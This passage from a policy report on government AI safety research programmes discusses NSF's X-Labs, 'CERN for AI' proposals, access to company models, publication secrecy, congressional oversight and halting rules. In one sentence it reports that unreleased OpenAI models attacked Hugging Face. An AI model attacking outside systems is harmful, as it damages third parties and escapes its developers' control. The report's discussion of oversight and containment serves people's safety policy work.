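The National Science Foundation is now trying something similar with X-Labs. Teams can receive up to $50 million a year and control their own staffing, partnerships and intellectual property, according to Smith's *NSF Unveils $1.5B X-Labs Program to Accelerate Breakthrough Science, Quantum Innovation* (2026). The programme's $1.5 billion over ten years would support an average of only three teams at a time if each received the maximum. The agency launched X-Labs while the White House was proposing to cut the agency's total budget by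 more than half, as R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough’* (2026) reports.

By November 2026 NSF had chosen five topics for X-Labs, including quantum systems and AI for physical machines, but none was specifically about AI safety, biodefence or cybersecurity. NSF also wants teams to produce platforms that private investors will pay to expand. This condition is a poor fit for protective technology with no natural market, so NSF would probably have to change it before using X-Labs for safety.

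### A CERN for AI

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, opened in 1954. Its member countries share the cost of machines that no university could afford. Its founders chose Switzerland for the country's neutrality, and even the Soviet Union signed cooperation agreements with CERN, starting in 1967.

People who want a "CERN for AI" often mean different things. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a laboratory for training advanced models, one for applying AI to fields such as clean energy and medicine, and one for AI safety. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts and finds no consistent view of the laboratory's form or purpose. Some proposals don't copy CERN. The International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, for example,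 starts from the ARPA model and adds rules for safety, openness and democratic accountability.

In an earlier report, the International Center for Future Generations proposed that this laboratory make trustworthy AI its core mission and pursue several approaches at once. It estimated that competitive computing would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The annual cost would be roughly 2% of what the four largest American technology companies plan to spend in 2026, so calling it competitive now looks optimistic. A laboratory that only did safety research could manage with less, but it would have to borrow models from companies.

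An international laboratory could recruit from many countries, and its results might be more credible to governments that distrust American tests. But every member would have reasons to keep its best AI to itself, whereas particle physics, CERN's field, has little direct military use. A European Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the EU's own version was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic (*Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*). That restriction could leave out Switzerland, which hosts CERN.

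Governments may find it easier to share inspections than to share a laboratory. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing of advanced models and asked UN members to consider creating an institution to set standards and verify compliance (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

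### Getting access to company models

Whichever institution runs an AI programme, its researchers will need access to companies' models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body funded by the industry, backed by the government and overseen by a board with a majority of independent members. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests could later become compulsory for the American market. Anthropic's Dario Amodei instead wants a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

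Testing before release would miss some of the most serious risks. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so a 30-day review might not have begun. A research programme would need access during training and a rule for what happens when it finds something dangerous. In return, companies would reasonably want their trade secrets protected, and Poneman's separate laboratory teams are one way to protect them.

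### Secrecy and dangerous knowledge

A safety programme has to publish enough for others to use its defences and check its claims, but some of its results would help attackers. The forum post *An International Manhattan Project for Artificial Intelligence* suggests protecting discoveries with military-grade security and perhaps publishing them eventually. A better rule would set the publication date in advance and require officials to justify any delay.

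The right amount of secrecy depends on the research finding. Software engineers already delay publishing the details of a flaw. AI researchers can publish a method for detecting faults and its scores, but keep some test models secret so that developers cannot train their systems to pass. Vaccine researchers can usually publish a successful design, while restricting instructions for making a virus more dangerous.

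Defensive research can also increase the danger by giving more people the means to attack. Suppose a project makes attacks 20% less likely to succeed but leads to 10% more attempts. Successful attacks fall by 12%, since $0.8 \times 1.1 = 0.88$, but they would increase if attempts rose by more than 25%. Slow adoption of the defence adds to the danger, because an attacker can use a published method immediately.

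The Federation of American Scientists notes that testing whether a model can help design nuclear weapons may require secret weapons data. A secure centre that held both the data and the model would be an unusually attractive target for spies.

Reviewers from outside the programme should therefore assess the riskiest experiments before they begin, since nobody can take back the knowledge afterwards. The reviewers might delay useful work, and they would have to guess how many attackers there will be. Some defences largely avoid the dilemma, because engineers can clean indoor air or write memory-safe software without first inventing a new attack. That is a good reason to fund such work early.

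### What Congress should be able to check

Long research programmes need steady funding, but yearly appropriations are Congress's strongest form of control. Lewis wanted Congress to commit billions of dollars for several years and then protect the programme from its own interference. The Federation of American Scientists would give Congress more control, with a five-year authorisation, agreed milestones and annual reports. The centre's core work could then become permanent, while specific projects would need periodic renewal.

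Some protection from yearly budget decisions in Congress is sensible, since researchers cannot plan if their funding might disappear every autumn. But a programme that is expensive, partly secret and free of normal contracting rules needs more scrutiny than an ordinary one. Congress could fund the programme for several years at a time and still require it to publish its total budget, its goals and the results of its main tests. A few members of Congress and expert staff with security clearances could examine the rest.

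Those members would also need a way to hear from researchers who disagreed with the managers. The few politicians who knew about the atomic bomb project provided little independent oversight. GAO could review the programme at fixed intervals and investigate complaints, and it should have access to contracts that the public can't see.

### Stopping or handing over the work

Managers are badly placed to decide when their own programme should end. The law that creates it should cover at least four situations:

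- If the programme meets its goal, a named organisation takes over the product, with money to maintain it.
- If one approach fails a go/no-go test, its remaining money moves to another approach or returns to the Treasury.
- If the original threat disappears or changes, an independent board must approve any new purpose.
- If the work itself becomes too dangerous, someone outside the programme can stop it immediately.

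The rule for halting a project needs particular care. According to TechCentral, the shutdown of the Fable 5 AI model in mid-2026 showed that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight. Companies want a more orderly process. For a government programme, Congress could decide beforehand who may order a halt, what evidence they need and who can lift it. A halt should be easy to start but should expire unless the board renews it. Otherwise, rivals within the government could use it to kill a project they disliked.

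A protective product is usually harder to hand over than a bomb, because somebody has to keep persuading people to use it. Focused research organisations (FROs) plan from the start whether a foundation, a public body or a company will take over their tools. ARPA-H and ARPA-E employ staff to help move inventions into use. A national programme would need similar plans for vaccines that expire, software that needs updates and detectors that stop working on newer AI models.

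Some of a project's obligations last much longer than the emergency that prompted it. Eighty years after the Manhattan Project, most of the Energy Department's activities still involve running and cleaning up the nuclear weapons complex that grew out of it. A secure AI laboratory could leave a smaller problem of this kind if its researchers had deliberately made models dangerous. The laboratory's successor would have to guard the weights indefinitely, or destroy every copy and lose the chance to repeat the experiments.
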